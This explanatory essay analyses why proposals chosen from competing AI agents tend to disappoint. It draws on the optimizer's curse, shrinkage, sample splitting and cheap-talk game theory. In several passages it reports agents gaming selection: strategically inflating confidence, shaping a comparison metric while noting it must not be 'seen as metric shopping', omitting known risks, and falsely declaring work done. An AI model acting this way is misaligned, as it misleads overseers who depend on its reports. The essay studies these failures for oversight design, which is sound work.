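# Inflated claims when AI agents compete to have their proposals adopted

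## How competing proposals and limited slots create the problem

When several AI agents submit proposals and only a few proposals can go ahead, the winners tend to turn out worse than they looked. Their benefits are smaller than claimed, and they carry risks that the agents played down or left out. Planners of railways and tunnels encountered this pattern long before language models existed. It matters for AI because developers now assign many agents to one task and keep only the results that look best.

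An agent here is a language model connected to tools, such as a file system or a web browser, so that it can carry out a task over many steps. A coordinating agent assigns parts of its work to other agents, called subagents. In the documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, Anthropic describes a subagent as an assistant that works in its own context (the text the model can see) and "returns only the summary". Unless the coordinating agent inspects the files, it can judge the work only by the subagent's report.

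A proposer is an agent that submits a proposal and states its benefits and risks. The overseer is the person or AI system that reads the proposals and decides which to adopt. If a large language model (LLM) does the scoring or choosing, it is called an LLM judge. A slot is one of the limited places for adopted proposals. There are n proposals and k slots, with k smaller than n, so the overseer has to choose among the proposals.

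Commercial products already work this way. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes a "tournament" for Claude Code, in which several subagents attempt the same task using different approaches and a judging agent compares the results in pairs until one is left. One sample prompt asks for a tournament to pick the three best names for a software tool, so k is 3 in that case. The code editor Cursor added a similar step in December 2025. Several agents work on the same coding task, and when all have finished, a judge recommends one solution and explains the choice. According to Cursor, the judge also explores the codebase to confirm that the solutions are correct. In Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), the competing proposals are scientific hypotheses. One agent generates them, another ranks them through pairwise comparisons and simulated debates, and a human scientist reviews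 the final research proposal.

Systems collect competing proposals because a model's attempts vary in quality, and the best of many is usually better than the first. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, best-of-N sampling, which runs many independent agents and keeps the best result. Its tasks are ones where a verifier can score every attempt, such as formal proofs. The score doesn't depend on what an agent says about its proof, so boasting gains it nothing. Choosing the best attempt is harder without a verifier. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents produce a correct solution somewhere among their attempts more often than they pick it out. That gap leaves room for a proposal's wording to affect the choice.

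### A running example

Suppose ten proposers compete for two slots. Each proposal's true value is what it would deliver, net of costs and harms, if the overseer adopted it. The true values average 100, with a standard deviation of 10. If they follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the average, between 90 and 110.

Nobody knows the proposals' true values. Each proposer has only an estimate, with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10. The overseer accepts every stated value as accurate and adopts the two proposals with the highest ones.

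If all ten proposers state their estimates honestly, each has a 20% chance of a slot. If one adds 10 to its claim while the other nine stay honest, its chance rises to about 42% and each rival's falls to just under 18%. (These figures are an original calculation for this example, assuming independent bell-shaped distributions, not results from a published study.) The jump is large because the estimates are fairly close together. The spread of the true values and the spread of the errors combine to a standard deviation of about 14, so adding 10 moves a middling proposal past several rivals.

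The proposal is no better than before, so the extra 10 is inflation, the amount by which a stated net benefit exceeds what the proposer's own evidence supports. A real overseer would discount some of what it reads, and real rivals might inflate their claims too, so 42% is the result of exaggerating under favorable conditions and shouldn't be read as a forecast.

### Four sources of the gap

Suppose an overseer reviews a year of adopted proposals and finds that they delivered, on average, 10 less than stated. At least four different causes could explain the shortfall, and they call for different remedies.

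One reason winning proposals fall short of their estimates is chance. If ten agents compete for two slots, and all of them are honest and make estimates that are right on average, the top two still win partly because their errors happened to be upward. The resulting shortfall is called the optimizer's curse.

Another source of inflated claims is honest overconfidence, where the proposer reports its actual estimate but the estimate is too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), agents reviewed finished code changes written by the same model and estimated their chance of success. One model's estimates averaged 73%, while the true success rate was 35%. The agents had no rivals and were not competing for a slot.

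Agents may also inflate their claims in response to incentives. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) clearly distinguishes this from overconfidence. In its set-up, a coordinator gives its limited attention to the K agents that report the highest confidence. Each agent has a private belief about how likely its contribution is to be relevant, but may report a different probability. Better calibration makes the belief more accurate, but an agent with an accurate belief can still report a higher number to get chosen. These agents report a single probability rather than a written proposal with benefits and risks, but they compete for limited places in the same way.

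Researchers can study this kind of inflation without settling the hard question of whether a language model can intend to deceive. If the evidence stays the same but an agent's claims grow when being chosen is rewarded, the incentive is causing the inflation. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a small example. Anthropic gave three agents contradictory orders to move the same program into three different programming languages. In several runs with the Claude Mythos 5 model, the agents proposed to settle the conflict with a performance contest. One agent, whose assigned language was Rust, looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but still favor Rust. In its written reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". This is an anecdote, and no overseer was choosing among proposals, but the agent was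 shaping the comparison so that it would win.

Training can also teach a model to inflate its claims. Suppose a developer records which proposals the overseer adopted and trains the next version of the model to write more like them. In the running example, the adopted proposals have higher stated values than the rest, partly because of error or exaggeration. Training reinforces whatever went along with adoption, whether that was real quality or a confident tone and a short section on risks. After enough rounds, the model could write like the adopted proposals by default, without weighing its claims against the evidence. Training on how the proposals turned out would counteract this, but outcomes arrive late, and the developer sees them only for proposals that were carried out.

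Considering what would happen without competition helps tell these causes apart. With one proposal and a guaranteed slot, chance errors would average out to zero, because nobody would be picking the proposals that those errors made look better. Inflation in response to the contest would also stop. Overconfidence would remain, as would any habit of inflating claims already learned in training.

People have argued over this same distinction in transport planning, which has far better records. Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Survival of the Un-fittest*, reports on 258 transport projects in 20 countries, nine out of ten of which cost more than planned. Rail projects went over budget by 44.7% on average, and in a related sample, rail passenger traffic was 51.4% below forecast. Flyvbjerg rejects technical error as the explanation because honest mistakes should scatter around zero and shrink as methods improve,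 yet cost estimates had not improved in 70 years. He also finds optimism alone implausible, since a whole profession would have had to keep fooling itself for decades. The remaining explanation is strategy, which people who had worked on large British projects described fairly openly in interviews. One said promoters stress benefits because they know "their project is up against other projects and competing for scarce resources".

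Eliasson and Fosgerau, in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, reply that selection alone can produce such a bias, even if the original forecasts are unbiased. If they are right, lopsided errors among projects that got built don't prove lying, which weakens the statistical half of Flyvbjerg's case but not the interview evidence. Showing that selection can cause a shortfall also doesn't establish that it caused one this large. Selection and lying could easily both affect the same railway, and the average overrun alone isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

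### Leaving out a risk

An overseer who wants the best outcome cares about net value, which is the benefits minus the expected harm. The expected harm is the sum of each harm's size times its probability. If a proposal has a benefit of 115 and a 5% chance of an accident with a harm of 300, the expected harm is 15 and the net value is 100. If the proposer leaves out the accident, the overseer calculates a net value of 115. If the proposer mentions the accident but overstates the benefit as 130, the overseer also calculates 115, so the proposal gets the same rank either way.

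A false benefit is easier to catch than an omitted risk. An overseer can test a stated benefit or ask for the evidence, but has to think of a missing risk unprompted. Omission, leaving out a known risk or gap without stating anything false, can therefore be the safer way to raise a proposal's ranking.

In Flyvbjerg's interviews, a planner at a local transport authority said that planners often know the real costs but find it hard to pass them on, and that they know high costs reduce the chance of national funding. The budgets were also too low, so the case combined understated costs with silence about the real ones. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) distinguishes between planners underreporting risks unintentionally, out of optimism, and intentionally, to help a project along. According to the report, intentional underreporting is likely to explain more of the problem where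 political and organizational pressure is high.

AI agents may often omit information without any strategic motive. Anthropic's article on tournaments lists a failure it calls agentic laziness, in which an agent stops partway through a long task and declares the job done, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. That declaration is false, but a summary that accurately described the 35 finished items and didn't mention the rest would contain no false statement. A coordinator choosing among several such summaries might well prefer it to an honest one that listed 15 gaps, whether or not the omission was deliberate.

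### When inflation pays

How much a proposer gains by inflating depends first on how scarce the slots are. If the running example had one slot instead of two, adding 10 would raise the chance of adoption from 10% to about 25%. With eight slots, it would raise the chance from 80% to about 93%. The same exaggeration therefore multiplies a proposer's chances more when slots are scarcer. In percentage points, though, the gain is largest when about half the proposals get in. With five slots, the chance rises from 50% to about 74%. These figures come from the same calculation as before, with honest rivals and a trusting overseer.

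Inflation also depends on whether the overseer can check the claims before deciding. One run can settle whether a code change passes the existing tests, but a claim that the change will make next year's maintenance cheaper is harder to check in advance. Checking can also take a lot of computation. Google DeepMind spends most of Co-Scientist's computation on verifying hypotheses. The closest evidence on language models comes from Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), who told agents in *The Hunger Game Debate* that they could win only if an evaluator adopted their proposal. The agents' scores for competitive behavior were about six times as high on open-ended tasks as on questions with a known answer. The score is only a rough measure of inflation because it counts insults and alarmist language as well as puffery, which is exaggerated and uncheckable praise of one's own proposal.

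The last factor is what the proposer stands to gain or lose afterward. A building contractor who overpromises may lose the next job, but a Claude Code subagent works within a single session, and unless somebody keeps a record, an inflated proposal won't affect how its later ones are judged. Anthropic says more generally that agents "enter the market with no reputation to lose".

An overseer can only partly solve the problem by penalizing inaccurate claims. Zhou and colleagues consider a proposer just below the cutoff. Suppose a slot is worth b to the proposer, and overstating its confidence by d brings an average penalty of ηd², where η (eta) sets how harsh the penalty is. If the overstatement is enough to win the slot, the proposer comes out ahead whenever b is greater than ηd². With b at 1 and η at 10, a proposer that falls 0.1 short takes a penalty of 0.1 to win a slot worth 1, and any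 proposer within about 0.3 of the cutoff benefits from exaggerating. Raising η to 1,000 narrows that band to about 0.03. No finite penalty of this form closes it, because the penalty shrinks toward zero as the overstatement gets smaller, while the slot's value stays the same.

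## Why chosen proposals disappoint even when every claim is honest

The optimizer's curse arises even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that repeated estimates of a proposal truly worth 100, each with fresh errors, would average 100. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that a decision maker who takes such estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect disappointment.

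Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof of the result in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The pick is the option with the highest estimate, and the best is the option with the highest true value. They may be the same option. The shortfall is the pick's estimate minus its true value.

1. The best option is worth at least as much as the pick. The shortfall is therefore at least as large as the pick's estimate minus the best option's true value.
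2. The pick's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate. The shortfall is therefore at least as large as the best option's estimate minus the best option's true value.
3. That difference is the error in a single estimate, for an option that the errors had no part in choosing. Because the estimates are unbiased, it averages zero.

So the average shortfall is never negative, and it is positive whenever errors sometimes push another option ahead of the best one. The proof doesn't assume normal distributions or independent errors. It also works for k slots, if we replace the single pick and the single best option with the totals for the k picks and the k truly best proposals.

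In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options each have a true value of zero, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who picks that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The expected disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten. Equal true values are in a sense the worst case, because no option would stand out even with perfect estimates.

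Disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Its table for three options with evenly spaced true values put the disappointment at 0.22 for a spacing of 1 and 0.05 for a spacing of 2. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected these figures to 0.54 and 0.21 after a reader, Tim Nieman, pointed out a mistake, which they traced to their simulation. With a spacing of 1, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time but still expects half a standard deviation too much. The old table still circulates, including in Ben-Haim's notes.

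### The size of the shortfall

In the running example the true values differ too, and there are two slots instead of one. A formula for that case takes three steps. The standard deviation of the true values is τ (tau) and that of the errors is σ (sigma), both 10 in the example. The estimates vary with both the true values and the errors, so their standard deviation is s = √(τ² + σ²), or about 14.1.

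If true values and errors both follow bell curves, then on average error accounts for a share σ²/s² of an estimate's distance above the group average. Here that share is one half. If a proposal's estimate is 120, which is 20 points above the group average, error accounts for 10 of those points on average, and the proposal's true value is about 110.

Order statistics, the sorted values of random draws, give how far above average the winners' estimates are. For ten draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest value averages 1.54 and the second-highest 1.00. The average of the top k values, m, is therefore 1.27 for k = 2, so the two winners' estimates average 100 + 14.1 × 1.27, or about 118.

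Multiplying the winners' lead by the share that is error gives the expected shortfall:

shortfall = (σ²/s²) × (s × m) = (σ²/s) × m

In the example this is 100/14.1 × 1.27, or 9.0. The winners' claimed value is about 118, and their actual value is about 109. For a single slot, the formula agrees with one that Arbuzov (2026) derives in *Decision System Engineering* for any system that picks the top scorer from a noisy ranking.

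If the earlier overseer, whose adopted proposals delivered 10 less than stated, had been running this contest, a shortfall of 9 would have been expected even with honest proposers. The overseer would need well over a hundred rounds to tell the remaining 1 apart from luck.

The table applies the formula to other numbers of proposals and slots, leaving everything else in the example the same.

| Proposals | Slots | Promised | Delivered | Shortfall |
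|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 112.0 | 106.0 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 121.8 | 110.9 | 10.9 |
| 10 | 2 | 118.0 | 109.0 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 110.4 | 105.2 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| 50 | 2 | 129.0 | 114.5 | 14.5 |
| 50 | 10 | 119.4 | 109.7 | 9.7 |

The shortfall depends mostly on the fraction of proposals that are chosen. Going from 10 proposals to 50 makes it much worse if there are still two slots, but hardly changes it if the slots increase to 10. It also grows slowly once the pool is very large. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on best-of-N sampling, gives the standard bound for a single winner: the expected maximum of N draws is at most √(2 ln N).

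The delivered value also rises with the size of the pool, so collecting more proposals is still worthwhile. Picking the highest estimate remains the right choice as long as all the estimates are equally noisy, and the mistake is only in the forecast. *The optimizer's curse*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, makes the same distinction and describes how the problem arises over many small choices. If a planner makes the best-looking choice at every branch of a decision tree and then averages the estimated values, the estimate for the whole tree comes out too high. A coordinating agent could easily run into this if it divides a project into 20 parts and adopts the proposal with the highest estimate out of ten for each. The winning estimates total 2,435, but the delivered value is about 2,218. Ordinary errors would mostly cancel over 20 parts, but these are all biased upward.

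Errors that the proposers share do less harm. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing one oil field that all use the same estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks better by a similar amount, so the mistake has little effect on which plan wins. Ten agents that run on the same model and read the same files probably share much of their error too. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5 in the running example, the shortfall would drop from 9.0 to 5.2, and the winners would deliver slightly more, about 110.4. This only holds if the shared error averages zero, because any shared overconfidence would add to the shortfall in full.

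### Underestimated risks

When an overseer ranks proposals by benefit minus expected harm, a proposal moves up if its proposer happens to overestimate the benefit, and moves up just as far if the proposer underestimates the harm by the same amount. The adopted proposals will therefore tend to have overestimated benefits and underestimated harms, even if nobody has hidden anything.

If the two errors are independent, the shortfall divides between them in proportion to their variances. Suppose the benefit estimates have an error with a standard deviation of 6 and the harm estimates one of 8. The variances, 36 and 64, add up to 100, so the net estimate still has a standard deviation of 10. About 3 points of the 9-point shortfall come from overstated benefits and about 6 from understated harm. The harm estimates contribute nearly twice as much even though their standard deviation is only a third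 larger. If proposers who overrate their benefits also tend to underrate their harms, both parts get larger.

Rare accidents are a likely source of noisy harm estimates. In the earlier example, a 5% chance of an accident with a harm of 300 counted for 15 points. A careful proposer could easily put the chance at 2% or 8% on the same evidence, which would make the expected harm 6 or 24. A proposer that settles on 2% gains 9 points in the ranking over one that correctly says 5%. An overseer who later checks the adopted proposals would find more accidents than they predicted, and might wrongly conclude that the proposers had concealed the risks.

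The same split appears in real transport planning. The selection bias that Eliasson and Fosgerau describe affects both costs and benefits, and they show that it is bound to arise whenever forecasts influence which projects go ahead. An earlier version of their paper, *Optimism bias in project appraisal* (2013), uses a database of projects to argue that the bias may be substantial. Its examples also suggest that ranking projects by benefit-cost ratio is still useful when both benefits and costs are very uncertain. Similarly, in the running example, the winners deliver 9 less than claimed but still beat the average proposal by 9.

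### Unequal noise and unequal bias

So far every proposer has been equally accurate. If accuracy varies, choosing the highest estimate favors the least accurate proposers. Suppose one of the ten has errors with a standard deviation of 20 while the other nine stay at 10. Its proposals are no better on average, but its estimates are more spread out, so more of them land at the very top. Its chance of a slot rises from 20% to about 29%. When it wins, it promises about 125 and delivers about 105. (This is an original calculation with the same assumptions as before.)

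A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labeled correctly. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but each label has a random error equal to the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. In the commenter's draw, five of the nine noisy labels came out above 50, and the highest was 60. Someone who took the five boxes with the highest labels would have got 45 coins in each and left behind the box with 50.

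Auctions have a well-known version of this problem, called the winner's curse. When several bidders estimate the value of an item that is worth the same to all of them, the one who overestimates it most tends to win. When contractors bid for a job and the lowest price wins, the winner has probably underestimated the cost. Arbuzov calculates that if ten bidders each bid their estimate and the highest bid wins, a bidder with a perfect estimate wins only when the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. The calculation leaves out that experienced bidders protect themselves by bidding less than their estimate.

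Bias has a similar effect. Suppose one honest proposer's estimates run 10 too high. It gets a slot about 42% of the time, the same as if it had added the 10 on purpose, because the overseer sees the same number in both cases. If all ten proposers run 10 too high, the ranking doesn't change, so the same two win, but the shortfall grows from 9 to 19. An overseer who only wants to pick the right proposals should therefore worry about differences in bias between proposers, while one who also needs an accurate forecast has to worry about their shared bias too.

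### Best-of-n selection

The same effect occurs when language model developers generate many responses and use a reward model to pick one. A reward model learns from comparisons between responses to predict which ones people would prefer. The response with the top score probably has a score that is too high. The responses make no claims about their own quality, so the error is in the overseer's scoring.

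In the best-known early experiments, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed reward model in place of human preferences and trained other reward models to imitate it. As they selected more strongly for high scores from an imitation, quality as measured by the original model first improved, then leveled off or fell. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated this kind of experiment to test how the amount of training data affects the limit on improvement. The original model had 70 billion parameters, and the imitations had between 0.6 and 4 billion. The imitations learned from up to 300,000 comparisons, then chose among as many as 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

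The best quality that selection could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This growth is so slow that a much larger pool of candidates helps little without far more data for the judge. For the smallest imitation, a plain logarithm fit about equally well and supports the same practical conclusion. Aouad and colleagues compare the process to using noisy evidence to choose among random draws from a bell curve, which is also how the running example works.

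But the running example can't explain why quality sometimes falls, because half of every extra point promised there is real, so a larger pool always delivers more. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score can be wrong without causing any decline. If a judge adds the same constant to every score, it still ranks the responses perfectly. Quality falls only if the errors are related to what the selection favors. A judge that overrates confident writing could have this problem, because a larger pool would contain more extreme examples of it.

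### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as noisy evidence and combining it with a prior, meaning what the overseer believed about such proposals before reading this one. They describe these Bayesian methods as "disciplined skepticism". With bell curves, the calculation reduces to shrinkage, which moves each estimate toward the group average:

adjusted value = group average + λ × (stated value − group average), where λ = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

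The factor λ (lambda) is the share of the variation in estimates that reflects real differences, which is one half in the running example. The top claim averages 121.8 and shrinks to 110.9, and the second averages 114.2 and shrinks to 107.1. The winners deliver an average of 109, the mean of the two shrunken figures.

This works because the adjusted value is the average true value of all the proposals that would come with the same claim. The overseer needs that average because it knows the claim but not the true value. An unbiased estimate doesn't provide it, because such an estimate is right on average only across repeated estimates of one proposal. If the prior is right, picking the highest adjusted values causes no further disappointment.

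If all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinking them leaves their order unchanged, so the same two proposals win. The correction can still affect whether the overseer should adopt anything. If an existing system already delivers 112, for example, adjusting a proposal's estimate from 118 to 109 gives the overseer a reason to keep the existing system.

When noise differs between proposers, shrinkage also changes who wins. For the proposer whose errors have a standard deviation of 20, λ is 100/500, or 0.2, so its claim of 125 shrinks to 105. A claim of 115 from one of the other proposers shrinks only to 107.5 and now ranks higher. The exact box in the coin example would win for the same reason.

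All of this depends on knowing τ and σ. If the overseer in the running example believed the errors had a standard deviation of 5 instead of 10, it would set λ at 0.8 and forecast 114.4 for its two winners, still more than 5 too high. The overseer can't work out τ and σ from the claims alone, because their total spread of about 14 combines real differences with error. To separate the two, it needs repeated independent estimates of the same proposals, or a record of how earlier proposals turned out.

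Companies that run online experiments are better placed, because they can estimate how noisy each result is from the number of users in the test. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, describe a common method that estimates τ by subtracting this noise from the observed spread. They warn that the method is unreliable with only a few options, and that it can pull down the estimate for a winner that really is far better than the rest. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, note that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so after selection. Their remedy gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor. In a longer version of the paper, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report that this remedy beat existing methods at removing bias and giving accurate margins of error on real experiments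 at Meta. A written proposal from an agent usually has no comparable measure of its noise, so these results show what is possible with much better data.

An honest claim may be a proposer's first estimate or one it has already shrunk toward typical results, and the overseer also needs to know which. If the proposer has already shrunk its estimates, they need no further correction. An overseer who shrank them again would underrate the winners, forecasting about 104.5 for proposals that deliver 109. Telling agents to "give your best estimate" doesn't make clear which number they should report.

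### Checking the winners again

A more direct remedy is to choose proposals using one set of evidence and forecast their value using another. If the overseer in the running example got a new estimate for each of its two winners, with independent errors, the new estimates would average 109, because the new errors, unlike the old ones, did not help those proposals win. Statisticians call this sample splitting when the two sets come from dividing one body of data.

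*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that a second sample isn't always enough. It examines 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that used data to design a better decision rule and then reported how much the rule would improve results. In 53 of them, the reported improvement came from a model that predicted what would have happened under the new rule, and such estimates are open to the optimizer's curse. In 35, the same model had also been used to choose the rule.

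Sample splitting, which fits a second model to fresh data, removes random error but not a mistake that both models make. In one example, a treatment's benefit rises steadily with the dose until just below the maximum, then collapses to zero. A straight line fits nearly all of the data very well, but it predicts a large benefit at the maximum dose and leads to choosing that dose, where the real benefit is zero. More data would produce the same line and choice. Sample splitting does work for the simpler task of choosing among a fixed list of options whose estimates are unbiased, as in the running example.

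Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 locations, using outcomes designed so that no assignment could raise overall employment. The usual evaluation methods still produced estimated gains of around 60%, comparable to the 22% to 75% in published studies of real refugee data. The published gains may still be real, but these methods would produce large estimates even if they weren't. After seeing the criticism, one of the teams behind the published studies produced new estimates by a method that doesn't rely on such a model.

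The same problem could arise if an overseer asks a second agent to check the winning proposals, because an agent that runs on the same model as the proposers may repeat their mistakes. In a study by Kaddour and colleagues, agents reviewing code from their own model were still overconfident about it. Adding more reviewers may not help much. In Arbuzov's model, twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would, while the random error in their average falls to 29% of a single judge's. Their verdict therefore looks much more reliable than one judge's but is nearly as biased. The correlation of 0.9 is an illustrative assumption, not a measurement of real language models.

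The best correction also depends on what the overseer wants to know. Berman and colleagues distinguish three quantities. In the running example with one slot, the winning proposal has a claimed value of 121.8 and delivers 110.9, while the truly best of the ten proposals is worth 115.4 on average. The first quantity is 10.9, the gap between the winner's claimed value and what it delivers. The second is 6.4, the gap between that claimed value and what the best proposal would have delivered. The third is the regret of 4.5, the value lost by not picking the best proposal.

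In their simulations, no method was best for all three. Uncorrected estimates were best for choosing, because splitting the data leaves less evidence for the choice and so increases regret. For forecasting the winner's results, the best method depended on how different the options were. When they were truly equal, bias was best removed by cross-fitting, which chooses on one half of the data and estimates on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the results. When one option was clearly better, the uncorrected estimate did best because there was little bias to remove. In simulations modeled on a commercial testing platform, cross-fitting had the least bias, but shrinkage had the smallest mean squared error, which also counts random error. An overseer could therefore reasonably choose using all its evidence and correct only the forecast.

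### Proposers who expect a correction

Shrinkage works when claims are honest, but it gives proposers a reason to exaggerate. If proposers know that the overseer halves every claim's distance from 100, one with an estimate of 110 can claim 120 and get an adjusted value of 110 instead of 105. If all ten proposers double their distance from 100 in this way, the ranking doesn't change, but the overseer's adjusted forecast for the two winners returns to 118, while they still deliver 109. The overseer could respond by lowering λ to 0.25, but the proposers could then exaggerate further.

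If the overseer adjusts for each proposer's noise but relies on the proposers to report it, they have another way to inflate their scores. The noisy proposer in the earlier example could report that its errors have a standard deviation of 5 instead of 20. The overseer would then shrink its claim of 125 to 120 instead of 105, even though the proposer hadn't changed its stated benefits or risks.

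## What game theory predicts when proposers compete for scarce slots

If proposers answer every correction with more exaggeration, the escalation must eventually stop. Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In the simplest kind of contest, it predicts that the overseer will end up learning nothing from the claims. It also predicts that a proposer that cares only about winning will still admit that its project is poor in some other contests. The outcome depends heavily on what the proposer can expect if it loses this time and what evidence it can offer.

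### One slot and one round

In the simplest contest, proposers use cheap talk, meaning claims that they can make freely and that the overseer can't check before deciding. Suppose two proposers compete for one slot. Each has a project that is either good (worth 10) or poor (worth 2), and only that proposer knows which. Nine projects in ten are poor. A proposer receives the value of its own project if the overseer adopts it, and nothing otherwise.

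Suppose also that the overseer believes what it reads. A proposer that admits its project is poor has a 45% chance of winning, because it can win only by a coin toss against a rival whose project is also poor. If it calls the project good, it beats a poor rival every time and ties with a good one, which raises its chance to 95%. Lying carries no penalty, so the proposer lies, and its rival has the same reason to. Once both call every project good, reading the proposals no longer helps the overseer choose between them.

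Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing only their own strategy. Schmidbauer (2016) points out in *Multi-period competitive cheap talk with very biased experts* that babbling is the only equilibrium when proposers like these compete in a single round.

Babbling makes the overseer's choices worse, but the chosen projects don't necessarily deliver less than the overseer expects. In this example, a project picked at random is worth 2.8 on average, and an overseer who understands the situation expects exactly that. Honest reports would have raised the average to about 3.5, but comparing expected with delivered value would never reveal that loss. An overseer who took the claims at face value would expect 10 and still get 2.8. The incentive to lie therefore produces a shortfall only when the overseer trusts the claims too much, which standard models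 assume doesn't happen.

### A second chance

Honesty becomes possible if the overseer can turn everyone down and wait. *Project selection with biased advice* (Martínez-Carrasco, Schmidbauer and Hamman, 2025) simplifies Schmidbauer's model to study this case. In it, n proposers compete for one slot. Each has a project that is poor (worth l) with probability r, and otherwise good (worth h). The proposers all report "high" or "low" at the same time, and the overseer adopts one project or none. If it adopts none, every proposer draws a new project and the contest repeats until the overseer adopts one. Waiting carries no penalty, and nobody can bring back a rejected project.

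In a truth-telling equilibrium, no proposer gains by lying if the others are honest. To find when one exists, we can assume that everyone else is honest and that the overseer picks at random among the projects reported as high. A proposer with a good project has no reason to report it as low, so only a proposer with a poor one might lie.

1. Before the draw, each honest proposer has a 1/n chance of being the eventual winner, and the winning project is always good. Taking part is therefore worth h/n.
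2. A proposer that draws a poor project and admits it stays in the contest only if all its rivals have drawn poor projects too, which has probability rⁿ⁻¹. Honesty is worth rⁿ⁻¹ × h/n.
3. A proposer that reports "high" wins with probability (1 + r + … + rⁿ⁻¹)/n. With two proposers, for example, it wins outright with probability r and ties with probability 1 − r, which comes to (1 + r)/2. If the report was a lie, winning brings only l.
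4. Honesty pays if its value is at least as large as the value of lying. Both sides contain a division by n, which cancels.

The condition for honesty is therefore:

h × rⁿ⁻¹ / (1 + r + … + rⁿ⁻¹) ≥ l

The margin, the left side minus l, is how much more a poor project could be worth before a proposer would gain by lying. The table uses the values from the example above, r = 0.9, h = 10 and l = 2. Martínez-Carrasco and colleagues give the margins for two and three proposers, and the rest follow from the same formulas.

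| Proposers | Value of lying | Value of honesty | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.90 | 4.50 | 2.74 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 2.70 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 1.72 | 1.82 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 1.31 | −0.40 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.39 | −1.41 |

Proposers stay honest when up to four compete, but not when there are five. Lying becomes a little less valuable as rivals join, because more of them may have good projects. Honesty loses value much faster, because each extra rival makes it more likely that the contest will end before the honest proposer gets a better draw.

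The formula also implies that honesty is easier when good projects are rare. With two proposers, lowering r from 0.9 to 0.6 cuts the margin from 2.74 to 1.75. When most projects are poor, a proposer that admits its own is poor can be fairly confident that nobody else will win this round.

### How demanding the condition is

The fraction in the condition is at most 1/n, because each of the n terms in its denominator is at least as large as its numerator. Honesty therefore requires a good project to be worth at least n times as much as a poor one, however rare good projects are. In the running example, the proposals' true values mostly lie between 90 and 110, so hardly any fresh draw would be worth the risk of losing the slot. Even with only two proposers, they would not report honestly.

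The model also assumes that the winner receives the value of its own project. If a developer rewards an agent just for being chosen, the agent gains as much from a poor project as from a good one, so h equals l. The condition then fails for any number of rivals. A second chance helps only if the agent has some stake in how the adopted proposal turns out.

Schmidbauer's original version, in which a project can have any value in a range, is no more encouraging. Proposers recommend every project above some threshold, and the threshold falls as rivals join. In one example, values run from 0 to 1 and cluster near the two ends, and a payoff delayed by one round is worth 70% as much. With one proposer, the threshold is 0.484, so the proposer admits that nearly half of all projects are too weak. The threshold falls to 0.136 with two proposers and 0.021 with three. With five or more it is zero, so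 proposers recommend every project and their recommendations carry no information, which is babbling. If values are spread evenly instead, two proposers are enough to cause babbling.

The overseer's average payoff in the clustered example is 0.691 with one proposer, 0.735 with two, 0.657 with three, 0.568 with four and 0.5 with five. A second proposer helps because a good project turns up sooner. After that, each additional proposer lowers the payoff because the harm from less honest proposals outweighs the benefit of finding a good project sooner. When waiting does little or no harm, Schmidbauer finds that the overseer does best by listening to a single proposer.

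An overseer with too many proposers can restore honesty by ignoring some of them. In the table's example, it could announce that it will ignore one of the five, which would give the other four a reason to be honest again, though the ignored proposer could say anything. The overseer would then get a project worth 10 after about three rounds on average, instead of a random one worth 2.8. But the margin is only 0.12, so a small change in the projects' values would undo this.

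Previous sections used two slots, while these models have one. Martínez-Carrasco and colleagues remark that their findings would be qualitatively the same with several slots, as long as there are fewer slots than proposers. Schmidbauer mentions an earlier version in which the overseer fills several slots over multiple rounds and each winner drops out. More slots make the reports more honest in that version, because a rival's win doesn't end the contest for everyone else. Extra slots wouldn't help if the overseer filled them all in the first round, because the losers would have no later round to wait for.

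### Why a one-off subagent has no such reason

A subagent in a coding tool usually resembles the one-round case, because it finishes once it returns its summary. In a tournament that always produces a winner, the overseer can't reject every proposal, so an agent that admits its proposal is weak just loses the slot to a rival.

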